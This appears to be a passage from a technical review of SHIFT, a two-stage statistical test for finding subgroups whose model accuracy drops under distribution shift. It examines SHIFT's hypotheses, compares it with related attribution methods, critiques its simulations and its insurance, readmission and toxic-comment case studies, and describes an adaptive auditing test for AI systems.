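The tool flags improvements as well as drops. To test for harmful drops with a controlled false-alarm rate, the analyst would need to add a tolerance and ignore improvements. The analyst could then use the bootstrap to account for overlap between groups, and a smaller significance level for each comparison if monitoring continues. The table compares this approach with the others.

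| Method | Null hypothesis | Output | Error controlled | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, each first-stage test | No allowed group has a covariate part, or an outcome part, above the tolerance | One alarm and a marked group | Probability of a false alarm, in large samples | Overlap and sufficiently accurate nuisance models |
| Strong-calibration test | Nobody's true risk exceeds the predicted risk by more than the tolerance | One alarm | Probability of a false alarm, at any sample size | A single split and no minimum group size |
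| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average loss has risen by no more than the tolerance | An alarm at any time | Probability of ever raising a false alarm | Independent records with true outcomes |
| Cherian and Candès, bounds | None, since the method estimates disparities | A bound for every group | Probability that any bound is wrong, in large samples | Bounded loss and finite VC dimension |
| Cherian and Candès, flags | The group's disparity is within the tolerance | A list of groups | Expected share of false flags, in large samples | Finite list, known target value, and disjoint groups or a 0-or-1 loss |
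| Tang and colleagues, joint test | No listed group has a disparity | One verdict for the whole list | Probability of a false rejection, in large samples | Finite list without redundant groups, and a known target value |
| Müller and colleagues | The expected outcome for people with given features is below the threshold | A set of features | Probability that anyone selected is below the threshold | A generalized linear model or a known direction for each feature |
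| Giobergia and colleagues | The group's accuracy has not changed | A ranked list of groups | None proved | Groups chosen before monitoring begins |

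## Testing which variables account for the drop

After a first-stage alarm, the hospital still does not know which variables to investigate. SHIFT's second stage takes a small set of variables, works out what hospital B's data would look like if only those variables had shifted, and tests whether any subgroup still has an unexplained drop above the tolerance. The analyst runs this stage only for the kind of shift that raised the alarm.

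With 34 features, there are about 17 billion possible sets of variables, so Singh and colleagues test only a short list of them, such as single variables or broad categories like demographics and employment. They expect this to be useful because many real shifts involve only a few variables.

### A shift in only a few variables

Let x_s stand for the chosen variables and x_-s for the rest. For outcome shift, the candidate is

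p_s(y | x) = p1(y | x_s, μ0(x)).

Here μ0(x) is the source risk, the probability that a patient with features x would have had the outcome in hospital A. The candidate assigns each hospital B patient the average outcome rate among hospital B patients with the same source risk and the same values of the chosen variables. The other variables affect the assigned rate only through the source risk.

Suppose kidney disease and diabetes each affect half of all patients, independently of each other. The model predicts that nobody will be readmitted, so its error rate equals the readmission rate. In hospital A that rate is 20% for everyone. In hospital B it is 40% for patients with kidney disease and 20% for the rest.

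| Patients | Hospital A | Hospital B | If only kidney disease shifted | If only diabetes shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 20% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Without kidney disease | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

The kidney-disease candidate matches hospital B exactly. The diabetes candidate leaves 10 points unexplained among patients with kidney disease. If Z_s(x) is the expected loss under the candidate, the null hypothesis is that, for every allowed subgroup A,

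E1[Z1 − Z_s | A] ≤ τ.

This is the first-stage outcome hypothesis with Z_s in place of Z0. With a tolerance of 5 points, it is true for kidney disease and false for diabetes.

The formula has to include the source risk because variables other than the chosen ones may affect outcomes in both hospitals. Feng and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on decomposing performance gaps, point out that a candidate based on the chosen variables alone would generally differ from hospital A's outcomes even if nothing had changed. For example, if older patients are readmitted more often at both hospitals, a candidate based only on diabetes would still give old and young patients with the same diabetes status the same rate.

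For covariate shift, the candidate is

p_s(x) = p1(x_s) p0(x_-s | x_s).

The chosen variables have hospital B's distribution, and the other variables depend on them as they did in hospital A. If the chosen variable is age and hospital B has more older patients, the illnesses of old age also become more common, at hospital A's rates for each age. This is a natural assumption when the chosen variables come before the others causally. With E_s as the average under the candidate, the null hypothesis is that, for every allowed subgroup A,

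E1[Z0 | A] − E_s[Z0 | A] ≤ τ.

Each candidate has its own detector, so the group that provides evidence against a candidate can differ from the group in which the test first detected a drop in accuracy. For outcomes, the detector marks people for whom Ẑ1(x) − Ẑ_s(x) exceeds the tolerance.

### The reversed burden of proof

In the first stage, SHIFT raises an alarm when a test rejects, but in the second stage it flags a set of variables when the test does not reject (p-value above α). If one of the candidate sets describes the true shift, SHIFT leaves it off the list with probability at most α in large samples. This bound holds for any number of candidates, because SHIFT omits the right set only if the test of that set wrongly rejects.

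The guarantee does not take the first-stage alarm into account. If the first stage detects a drop only half the time, the right set could be missing from up to 10% of the lists hospitals see, even with α at 5%.

This guarantee means that SHIFT flags almost everything when there is little data. In the earlier calculation for a 10-point drop with a tolerance of 5 points, the power was 23% with 100 group members in each dataset. If a second-stage test has the same power, SHIFT will wrongly flag diabetes 77% of the time. With five wrong sets on the list, it will flag nearly four on average. At 80% power, it will flag one on average. Like a small sample, a poor detector can make the wrong variables look like an explanation.

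Singh and colleagues plot the second-stage p-value as a "flag strength". A higher p-value may not mean a better explanation, because a noisier estimate can also produce one.

### Does a set that passes deserve to be called an explanation?

Halsey's warning that a conventional p-value never provides evidence for the null hypothesis applies here. Some wrong or uninformative sets will also pass however much data the hospital collects:

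- **Sets with extra variables.** If kidney disease explains the shift, so does kidney disease together with diabetes. An analyst should look for the smallest sets that pass.
- **Any variable, after a general rise in risk.** If readmissions in hospital B rise to 30% for everyone, the source risk alone explains the change, so even an irrelevant variable passes. Testing a candidate with no chosen variables would reveal this.
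- **Partial explanations.** If every patient's expected loss has risen by 8 points, a set that accounts for 3 of them passes, because the remaining 5 are within the tolerance.
- **Close substitutes.** Suppose a certain drug is prescribed to 99% of patients with kidney disease and 1% of the others. The drug passes as well as the disease, because too few patients have one without the other.

The hypotheses are also one-sided, so a candidate that predicts too large a drop can pass. Suppose older patients make up 20% of hospital A and 80% of hospital B, and the model is wrong for 40% of severely ill patients and 10% of the rest. In hospital A, 90% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are severely ill. In hospital B, the rate is only 60% for older patients and still 10% for younger ones. The covariate part of the drop is then 7.2 points. The age candidate keeps hospital A's 90% rate for older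 patients, so it predicts a drop of 14.4 points. It passes despite predicting twice the covariate part of the drop, because no subgroup does worse than it predicts. Singh and colleagues describe a good explanation as one that approximates the change in every subgroup, which is a stricter standard than the one they test.

They call the flagged variables "potentially important" and expect a human expert to check which of them are root causes before anyone changes the model. Their corrected tests tend to flag more sets than necessary, but they argue that this may be desirable if a team does not want to miss a possible fix. If no set passes, they suggest looking for other kinds of shift, including ones that involve more variables. A team can check a flagged variable using lineage, the records of where each feature came from and how software transformed it. Leest and colleagues note that lineage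 can locate a faulty component but does not measure its effect on the model.

Reversing the hypotheses, so that the test must show that a candidate set of variables explains the drop, would be much harder. One subgroup with an unexplained drop above the tolerance is enough to rule out a set, and a detector can find such a subgroup. To confirm a set, the analyst would have to show that no allowed subgroup has such a drop, which a test of a single subgroup cannot do.

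*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015) introduced a method that also tests sets of variables and keeps every set the test fails to reject. The null hypothesis is that the outcome depends on the variables in the set in the same way in every setting. But the method reports only the variables shared by all the sets it keeps. With little data, it keeps even the empty set and so reports no variables, whereas SHIFT would flag nearly everything.

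An analyst could likewise take the variables common to every set on SHIFT's list. If the list contains the right set with 95% probability, then these shared variables all belong to the right set with at least 95% probability. This helps only if the candidate sets overlap, and separate categories, such as health and education, have no variables in common.

### Why the source risk has to be in bins

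The one-step correction requires the estimated quantity to change smoothly when a nuisance model changes slightly. Comparing patients who have exactly the same source risk violates this requirement, because any change in a patient's estimated risk, even from 20% to 20.1%, moves the patient to a different comparison group.

Singh and colleagues therefore round each source risk to the nearest 2.5 percentage points, which divides the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 equal steps. Risks of 20% and 20.1% both become 20%, so a small error usually doesn't change the rounded value. The technique comes from the 2024 paper, which used 20 steps.

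Errors still matter near the edge of a bin, such as 21.25%. If risks are spread evenly and every estimate is off by half a percentage point, one patient in five ends up in the wrong bin. Singh and colleagues assume in their main text only that nobody's risk falls exactly on an edge, but the formal condition in their appendix requires a gap around each edge where nobody's risk falls. Risks that vary continuously generally don't leave such gaps.

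Bins also make the candidate less precise. A patient's source risk can be up to 1.25 points above the rounded value, and the candidate cannot reproduce that difference. This hardly matters with a tolerance of 5 points, but with a tolerance of 1 point it could make the test reject the right variables. An analyst with such a small tolerance should use more bins.

### Why a simple difference in loss misleads

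A simpler approach would be to ask whether the rise in expected loss, Z1(x) − Z0(x), depends only on the chosen variables. Singh and colleagues reject this with an example that uses the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability:

Z0(x) = σ(x1 + 0.5 × x2) and Z1(x) = σ(x1 + x2).

Only the effect of x2 has changed. But for people with x2 = 1, the rise in loss also depends on x1:

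| x1 | Loss in source | Loss in target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 7.6% | 11.9% | 4.3 points |
| 0 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 10.9 points |
| 3 | 97.1% | 98.2% | 1.1 points |

The sigmoid curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same change inside the function has a smaller effect on people whose loss is already near 0% or 100%. A test that required the difference to depend on x2 alone would reject x2, the only variable whose effect changed. If the test can use the source loss as well, x2 is enough, because

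Z1(x) = σ(σ⁻¹(Z0(x)) + 0.5 × x2).

SHIFT's outcome candidate includes the source risk, so it can represent this kind of change.

*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) avoids the problem by working in log-odds, the scale inside the sigmoid. Its method, SGShift, starts from the source model and searches for a correction that fits the target data with as few features as possible. In the example, the correction would be 0.5 × x2.

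One version, SGShift-K, compares each feature with knockoffs, which are artificial copies that have the same correlations with the other features but no link of their own to the outcome. It selects a feature only if it is clearly more useful than its copies, which limits the expected share of selections that are false. As in most statistical tests, a feature is presumed irrelevant until the data show otherwise, so with little data the method tends to miss features instead of flagging too many.

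Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three health datasets with simulated shifts in a few features. They measured the probability that a method ranks a shifted feature above an unshifted one. SGShift-K scored between 0.86 and 0.99, while a method that looks for patterns in the difference between two models' predictions scored between 0.64 and 0.83. The comparison somewhat favors SGShift because the shifts were simulated on the scale that it models. SGShift looks for changes in outcomes rather than in a particular model's loss, so it can select a feature whose change did not reduce accuracy.

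### Measuring how much each variable explains

The 2024 paper estimates how much of the variation in performance changes each set of variables explains. For outcome shift, the share is

1 − E1[(Z1 − Z_s)²] / E1[(Z1 − Z0)²].

In the kidney-disease example, the change is 20 points for half of all patients and zero for the rest, so the denominator, which is the average squared change, is 200. The kidney-disease candidate has no error and explains 100%. The diabetes candidate is off by 10 points for everyone, so it explains 1 − 100/200 = 50%. But a candidate with no chosen variables also explains 50%, because it gives everyone the same 30% rate. The method divides the credit using Shapley values, which average each variable's contribution over all possible orders of adding the variables. The general rise in risk gets 50%, kidney disease gets 50% and diabetes gets 0%. SHIFT would not report the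 general rise separately.

Feng and colleagues argue that measuring a candidate variable's effect on average performance is not enough, because the hypothetical shift used to measure it may never have happened. In one simulation, they changed the distribution of one variable but not how a second variable depended on it. Existing methods ranked the second variable higher, while theirs correctly ranked the first higher.

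They also studied a readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% for general patients to 53% for patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from covariate shift. Diagnoses of drug-induced or toxic conditions and of mental and substance use disorders in remission had the highest estimated contributions. Clinicians found this plausible because over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 records from each population, the confidence intervals were too wide to tell which of the two diagnoses contributed more.

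These intervals are more informative than a yes-or-no flag, but they need more data and become unreliable when a variable's importance is close to zero. The method also treats some features, such as age, sex and race, as a baseline that every candidate includes, so it doesn't measure their individual importance. For a model of insurance coverage that moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, the method ranked income as the most important variable for outcome shift.

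### Methods that assume a causal graph

A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) uses one to divide a change in data among mechanisms, each of which describes how one variable depends on its direct causes. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to explain a drop in a model's performance. They reweight the source records to represent a change in some mechanisms but not others, then use Shapley values to divide the average drop among the mechanisms. The shares add up to the whole drop, and a mechanism that has not changed has a share of zero.

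In one case, they moved a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from hospitals in the Midwest to hospitals in the South, after removing some older patients from the Midwestern data. Using only 250 records from the South, the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in prediction error to age. Adding data on older patients and retraining the model reduced the performance gap by 36.6%.

The method requires the complete graph and a record of every variable in it. When Zhang and colleagues reversed an arrow in a simulation, the method attributed part of the drop to each of two mechanisms even when only one had changed. Observational data generally cannot determine the direction of an arrow, so experts have to supply part of the graph.

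The method in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) requires only an ordering of the variables in which causes come before their effects. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor both differs between the settings and affects the features and the outcome. The estimator is doubly robust for each mechanism and provides standard errors and p-values.

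A causal graph is easier to justify when it has few mechanisms. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans and considered only two mechanisms: how hospitals acquire images and how experts mark them. When the expert changed, marking accounted for 7.4 points of the drop on average and acquisition for 1.6. When the imaging center changed, acquisition accounted for 6.5 and marking for 2.6. The data came from only 53 patients, and the spread around each average was larger than the average.

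SHIFT's covariate candidate also assumes a causal order in which the chosen variables come first, but SHIFT tests whether the resulting shift fits the data. This test can rule out a candidate that fits poorly, but it does not show that the assumed order is right.

| Method | What it needs | What it reports | Effect of having little data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, second stage | Outcomes from both settings and a list of variable sets | Sets that the test could not rule out | Flags nearly every set |
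| Feng and colleagues | Outcomes from both settings, usually with more records | Share of variation that each variable explains, with intervals | Wide intervals |
| Lyu and colleagues | A source model, target outcomes and a simple formula for the change | Variables whose link to the outcome changed | Misses variables |
| Zhang and colleagues | Outcomes from both settings, a complete causal graph and no unrecorded variables | Each mechanism's share of the average drop | Noisy shares |
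| Quintas-Martinez and colleagues | Outcomes from both settings, a causal order and no unrecorded common factor | Each mechanism's contribution to a change in an average, with standard errors | Large standard errors |

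## Results on simulated data and on three real datasets

Singh and colleagues tested SHIFT on simulated data and on three real datasets. In the simulations, they knew which people and which variables had changed, so they could check whether SHIFT gave the right answer. Nobody knows the true group in the real datasets, so the best available check there is whether acting on the answer helps.

In every simulation, the features follow normal distributions and the outcome is yes or no. The model under test is a logistic regression trained on 10,000 separate source records.

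### A small group that barely moves the average

The first simulation has ten features. The group makes up 7.8% of the data and consists of people whose first feature, X1, is above 3.5 or below −3.5. In the outcome version, the weight of X1 in the log-odds of the outcome falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for these people, and nothing changes for anyone else. Overall accuracy drops by only 0.5 percentage points. In the covariate version, only the average of X1 changes.

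Singh and colleagues probably used 2 as the standard deviation of each feature, although the paper gives it as the variance. A variance of 2 would put only 1.3% of people outside the range, while a standard deviation of 2 would put 8.0% outside it, which is close to the reported share. A standard deviation of 2 also implies an accuracy of 83.6% for the model in the second simulation, close to the reported 83.8%.

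They compared SHIFT with two kernel tests, which rely on a score of how similar two records are. The kernel conditional independence (KCI) test checks whether the loss still depends on the dataset among people with the same features. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test checks whether features and loss, taken together, differ between the datasets. Both tests check for changes of any size, so SHIFT's tolerance was zero. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm, with 95% intervals.

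| What changed | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the group | 56% (42–70%) | 26% (16–40%) | 6% (2–16%) |
| Average of X1 | 94% (84–98%) | 0% | 46% (32–60%) |

SHIFT detected both changes more often than either kernel test. MMD detected the outcome change in 6% of runs, which is about how often a test at the 5% level would report a change if nothing had changed.

KCI's 0% is harder to interpret because Singh and colleagues describe how they set up the kernel tests for outcome shift but not for covariate shift. If they used the same version of KCI for covariate shift, raising no alarms was correct, because the model's loss for people with the same features had not changed and the null hypothesis was therefore true.

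The paper contradicts itself on two details of this comparison. It says the rates come from 25 simulated datasets, but with 25 datasets every rate would be a multiple of 4%, which rules out 26%, 6%, 46% and 94%. All the rates and intervals fit 50 datasets. The main text also gives 8,000 records per setting, while the appendix gives 2,000 and explains that the kernel tests were too slow for more. The appendix is probably right, because KCI's running time typically grows with the cube of the number of records, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), so 8,000 records would take about 64 times as long as 2,000. SHIFT took under 10 minutes on real datasets of about 10,000 records.

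Whether 56% is good depends on how much accuracy the group lost, which Singh and colleagues do not report. If the group accounts for the whole 0.5-point drop, it lost 0.5 / 0.078 = 6.4 points. But the simulation's formulas imply that the group's error rate rises by about 22 points. Overall accuracy would then fall by about 1.8 points, though a single sample of 2,000 records could easily show a drop of only 0.5 points.

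SHIFT used 80% of the records for testing, so each set of test records had about 125 group members. An analyst who already knew the group and tested it directly would detect a 6.4-point drop a little under half the time and a 22-point drop almost always. If the true drop is 22 points, SHIFT lost nearly half of its potential power because it had to search for the group.

### How well SHIFT recovered the group

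Singh and colleagues say that SHIFT recovered the true group with "reasonable accuracy", 73.7% for the outcome change and 41.9% for the covariate change. They do not define accuracy here. If it is the share of people the detector classified correctly, both figures are low, because a detector that assigned nobody to the group would be right for 92.2% of people.

An accuracy of 73.7% means that the detector was wrong about 26.3% of people. Even if it found all of the 7.8% who were affected, it marked another 26.3% by mistake, so only 7.8 / (7.8 + 26.3) = 23% of the people it marked were affected. The zero tolerance probably explains many of these mistakes. Outside the group, the true rise in loss is zero, so the detector marks anyone whose estimated rise is even slightly positive. A tolerance of a few points would leave many of these people out.

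The 41.9% may also measure the wrong thing. A change in the average of X1 makes some values more common and others rarer across the whole population, so the people with extreme values aren't necessarily the group that loses the most accuracy.

Xu and Vreeken evaluate their search method, DiffSub, with more informative measures. Besides accuracy, they report precision (the share of marked people who belong to the true group), recall (the share of the true group that the method marks) and a score that combines the two. In their simulations, DiffSub reached high precision and good recall as the difference between the populations grew. Precision matters to a hospital that wants to contact affected patients or change the model only for them.

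### How strong the kernel tests are as competitors

KCI's low power may partly reflect how it was set up. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test's power depends heavily on the kernel for the conditioning variables, which here are the features that two people must share to count as comparable. This kernel determines how much weight the test gives to each region of the feature space. With a poor kernel, the test can average a change in one small region with many regions where nothing changed. The paper suggests a way to choose a better kernel, but shows that this method can also produce more false alarms.

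Singh and colleagues do not say how they chose their kernels. They did not include the faster approximations of KCI that *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes, which might have allowed a comparison on 8,000 records. Their results therefore show that SHIFT did better than these versions of the kernel tests on one kind of change, with ten features.

Part of the difficulty affects every method that compares people with the same features. Shah and Peters proved, as He and colleagues recount, that no test of conditional independence can limit false alarms for every continuous distribution and still have useful power. In their example, the connection between two variables lies in the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The same problem would arise if a patient's chances of being misclassified and of being treated at hospital B both depended on that decimal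 place of a laboratory value. Patients whose values looked the same would then have a higher error rate at hospital B, although nothing had changed for patients whose values were exactly the same.

No learned model would find such a pattern, so SHIFT's outcome test would attribute the higher error rate to a change in outcomes.

### False alarms and the right variables

The second simulation has four features and changes only how the outcome depends on them. The weight of X1 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of X2 from 0.5 to 0.4, while those of X3 and X4 stay the same. The model's accuracy falls from 83.8% to 77.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the change in X2 is too small to matter, so the second stage should flag only X1.

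The third simulation changes only the features. The distribution of X1 becomes narrower and moves closer to zero, and the average of X4 falls from 1 to 0. Accuracy falls from 90.9% to 85.5% because X1 has by far the largest weight, 2.5, and the outcome is hardest to predict when the weighted sum is near zero. X4 has a weight of only 0.1, so its shift hardly affects accuracy. The tolerance is 2 points, and again the second stage should flag only X1.

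In both simulations, SHIFT's first stage identified the right kind of shift. When Singh and colleagues repeated the second simulation with different sample sizes, the outcome test's power approached 100% as the samples grew, and the covariate test's false-alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. Each rate comes from 50 datasets, which is too few to measure false alarms precisely. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce two or fewer false alarms in 50 datasets about 11% of the time.

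In repeated runs of the third simulation with a tolerance of zero, the outcome test without the correction for errors in learned models raised false alarms even though outcomes had not changed. The correction kept false alarms under control, but it also reduced the second stage's power to rule out wrong sets of variables.

The table shows which variables each method flagged in the original versions of these simulations, with 8,000 records per setting. A dash means Singh and colleagues did not use the method for that kind of shift.

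| Method | Outcomes change | Features change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, given the tolerance | X1 | X1 |
| SHIFT | X1 | X1 |
| KCI | None | X1 and X4 |
| TE-VIM, a measure of variable importance | None | – |
| Regression of the outcome | X1 and X2 | – |
| Regression of the loss | None | – |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of one feature at a time | – | X1 and X4 |
| Score test of each feature given the others | – | X1 and X4 |

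SHIFT's entries use the median p-value across 50 datasets. A median above 5% means that SHIFT flagged the variable in at least half of them, so the table does not show how often SHIFT would give exactly the right list. The repeated runs provide better evidence for the outcome change, where the tests already ruled out X2, X3 and X4 nearly every time with 2,000 records.

Several of the other methods gave correct results for the different hypotheses they test. The regression of the outcome flagged X1 and X2 because both weights had changed, and it has no tolerance setting to exclude the smaller change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a single feature in two datasets, correctly detected that X4 had shifted. These results would still mislead an analyst who wants to know which shifts reduced accuracy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method tests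 the same hypotheses as SHIFT, so they adapted the closest ones.

### Health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

The first real dataset comes from the 2018 American Community Survey, run by the US Census Bureau. Singh and colleagues trained a neural network on 3,166 people in Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance. They compared its accuracy on another 3,166 people from Nebraska and 12,000 from Louisiana. The model's accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana, where 40.4% of people had public insurance, compared with 19.9% in Nebraska.

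With a tolerance of 5 points and a minimum group size of 5%, both first-stage tests raised an alarm. The outcome test flagged a group that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data, and the model's accuracy in that group fell by 19.4 points. According to the rules that summarize the detector, the affected people included unemployed people and people whose parents were not in the labor force. Singh and colleagues find this plausible because health insurance in the US is closely tied to employment.

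An ordinary check of average accuracy would have revealed this problem, so the case does not show that SHIFT can find a drop hidden by the average. The covariate and outcome parts of the overall drop add up to 13.7 points, so at least one of them exceeds 5 points for the population as a whole. The model probably lost a lot of accuracy outside the marked group too. If the group was equally common in both states, accuracy for everyone else fell by (13.7 − 0.506 × 19.4) / 0.494 = 7.9 points on average.

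Singh and colleagues chose this pair of states because earlier work had found a large drop between them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 algorithms on moves between US states and other settings. The accuracy of their best gradient-boosting model fell by 16.5 points from Nebraska to Louisiana. Using the method of Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, they attributed 62% of the drop, or about 10 points, to outcome shift. This result, from a different model, supports SHIFT's outcome alarm for the population as a whole but does not test whether SHIFT marked the correct half.

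Liu and colleagues also propose a way to find people whose outcomes have changed. They train one model on each dataset, giving more weight to the kinds of people who appear in both, then fit a small decision tree to the differences between the models' predictions. For income predictions moved from California to Puerto Rico, the method flagged college-educated people in business and education jobs. They call this a heuristic example rather than a rigorous analysis, and it has no significance test. Running the method on the insurance data would be an easy way to check the group that SHIFT found.

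For the second stage, Singh and colleagues sorted the 34 features into five categories. SHIFT flagged demographics as a possible explanation for both kinds of shift, while TE-VIM flagged only employment. The research group's 2024 method ranked income first, which is closer to TE-VIM's result because income belongs to the employment category. The categories are debatable, since parents' employment and military service count as health.

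### Retraining for one group or for everyone

Singh and colleagues then tested whether SHIFT's results could guide a repair. Using 2,000 more people from Louisiana, they updated the model in three ways:

- **General retraining:** a new model for everyone, using all the features.
- **Update based on TE-VIM:** a new model for everyone, using the employment features.
- **Targeted update:** a model that combines the original prediction with demographic features and applies only to the group SHIFT marked. Everyone else keeps the original model.

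They evaluated the updates by AUC on another 2,440 people from Louisiana. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person with public insurance than to a random person without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 50%. The table shows AUCs in percent, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Everyone | Group marked by SHIFT | Group harmed by general retraining | Group harmed by the TE-VIM update |
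|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 (67.0–71.4) | 59.0 (55.3–62.3) | Not given | Not given |
| General retraining | 73.0 (71.0–75.0) | 67.3 (64.0–70.4) | 41.8 (24.6–59.2) | Not given |
| TE-VIM update | 73.0 (71.0–75.1) | 64.9 (61.6–67.9) | Not given | 63.7 (56.6–70.5) |
| Targeted update | 74.8 (72.8–76.8) | 67.7 (64.4–70.4) | 66.4 (46.8–83.6) | 65.0 (57.5–71.5) |

The targeted update was clearly better than the original model, both overall and in the marked group. Its advantage over the other updates is much less certain. It had the highest AUC in every column, but its intervals always overlapped with theirs, and in the marked group it was only 0.4 points ahead of general retraining. All the updates were evaluated on the same people, so an interval for the difference between two of them could be narrower than this overlap suggests, but Singh and colleagues do not report one.

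The largest difference is in the group harmed by general retraining, where the AUC is 66.4% with the targeted update and 41.8% with general retraining. The very wide intervals suggest that this group is small. Singh and colleagues found it by running SHIFT again on the retrained model, so they chose a group in which that model did badly. They found the group in the last column the same way. These comparisons are biased toward the targeted update because the researchers did not look for groups in which it did badly. People outside the marked group keep the original model, so the targeted update cannot harm them, but it might reduce accuracy for some people inside the group.

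The experiment also cannot show that targeting caused the improvement, because the updates differ in who gets the new model, which features it uses, and whether it starts from the original predictions. A neural network trained on all 34 features with only 2,000 records may simply overfit. To isolate the effect of targeting, researchers could apply the same demographic update to everyone. They could also try a simple recalibration, since public insurance was about twice as common in Louisiana. Even the targeted update changes the model for about half of the people in Louisiana, because that many are in the marked group.

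Lyu and colleagues provide separate evidence that a repair may need only a few variables. In several real datasets where the link between features and outcomes had changed, their method, SGShift, recovered 90% of the lost performance with corrections that used less than a third of the features. In some cases, one feature was enough. Because the corrections apply to the whole population, these results don't support limiting an update to one group.

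### Readmission at an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital

The second case comes closest to the example of hospitals A and B. Singh and colleagues trained a model on 22,403 records from a well-resourced academic hospital to predict which heart-failure patients would return within 30 days. They compared its accuracy on 7,468 other records from that hospital and 6,515 from a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The main text describes the model as gradient-boosted trees, but the appendix describes it as a random forest.

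The readmission rate was 12.4% at the academic hospital and 18.5% at the safety-net hospital, where accuracy was 6.1 points lower. Both first-stage tests raised an alarm with a tolerance of 2 points. The covariate test marked 41.8% of the safety-net patients, whose accuracy was 15.4 points lower. The overall drop again exceeds twice the tolerance, so average accuracy alone would have given a warning. But here the loss may have been confined to the marked group, because the remaining patients lost no accuracy on average if that group was equally common at both hospitals.

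The second stage pointed to the number of emergency department visits as the main explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. Singh and colleagues reasoned that if one variable explains both, its definition may have changed. They checked each hospital's data extraction and found that the visit count had been extracted differently. After they corrected it, the covariate test no longer detected a shift.

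This is the strongest of the real-data examples because SHIFT led the researchers to an error they could verify without statistics. Correcting the extraction fixed the data, whereas retraining the model might have hidden the error.

Singh and colleagues do not report the p-value or accuracy after the correction, so some of the covariate problem may remain. They also do not say whether the outcome test still raised an alarm. If it did, the extraction error was only part of the explanation.

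A simpler check than a subgroup test might have found the same error. A team could have started with the model's most important feature and compared its definition at the two hospitals. That feature, the number of emergency visits, scored 0.499 on a standard measure of how much each feature affects the predictions. The next most important, hemoglobin, scored 0.233.

Singh and colleagues also offer another explanation for the affected group in the appendix. They find it unsurprising that the model does worse for patients with many emergency visits, because safety-net patients seek emergency care for very different reasons. Both explanations may be true. But someone who had stopped at this one would have missed the extraction error, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a team has found the cause.

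### Toxic comments that mention women

The third dataset, CivilComments, contains comments on online articles that people labeled as toxic or not. Singh and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a language model trained to recognize toxic comments. They used comments that mention women as the target data and all other comments as the source data. The model was 1.3 points less accurate on the comments that mention women.

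With a tolerance of 5 points and a minimum group size of 5%, the covariate test gave a p-value below 0.005 (reported as 0.00) and the outcome test gave 0.83. This is the only example with real data in which the average drop was smaller than the tolerance, so a check of average accuracy with the same tolerance would not have flagged a problem.

The example compares two parts of one dataset, so it does not test what happens when a model moves to another website or a later year. Its result is about a difference in accuracy between kinds of comments, and that difference may have existed since the model was trained.

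The high p-value for outcome shift is unsurprising. Liu and colleagues argue that outcome shift is less common for text and images than for tabular data, because a text or image usually contains most of the information needed to label it. Readers can judge whether a comment is toxic almost entirely from the comment itself, but a census record omits much of what determines a person's insurance.

The covariate alarm is less reliable than its p-value suggests, because the learned models had to work with the 768 numbers that represent each comment. Singh and colleagues respond that such models may still learn fast enough if only a few of the numbers matter, but they do not check whether this is true of the comments.

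Singh and colleagues described the marked group by combining their own reading with suggestions from the language model GPT-4o. They found that the target comments in the group were more often about politics, society, race and identity. They suggest that the classifier may have learned biases that add up when a comment mentions both women and race, but they did not test this. One test would be to label new comments by topic and compare the classifier's error rates.

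### Other evidence and tests of language models

Nearly all the evidence on SHIFT's performance comes from the researchers who developed it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication or detailed critique. The researchers' code is public, and the insurance and comment datasets are available to others, so both studies would be fairly easy to repeat. A more demanding test would be to take real records, change the outcomes of a known small group, and measure how often SHIFT detects the change and how many of the affected people it marks.

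Jean Feng's group has since developed a test for language models and other systems whose answers are expensive to check. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test whether any group of at least a minimum size has an accuracy below a chosen threshold. The auditor checks one answer at a time and uses the results to decide which kind of case to check next.

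Like the betting method described earlier, the test starts with a score of 1 and raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Suppose the accuracy threshold is 83% and the auditor suspects that a group's accuracy is only 60%. A correct answer multiplies the score by 0.60 / 0.83 = 0.72 and a wrong one by 0.40 / 0.17 = 2.35, so four wrong answers in a row at the start are enough to raise an alarm. Because the threshold is known in advance, the 5% limit on false alarms holds even for small samples, however the auditor chooses the cases.

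Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on a dataset of difficult science questions, using a simulated system that did worse in chemistry, especially at higher levels. They ran 100 simulations in each situation. The best version updated its estimate of the group's accuracy as answers came in and allowed for the time the auditor needed to find the group. It detected failing groups more often than tests that fixed their sampling plan in advance. An auditor who already knew the failing group needed as few as 15 to 25 answers.

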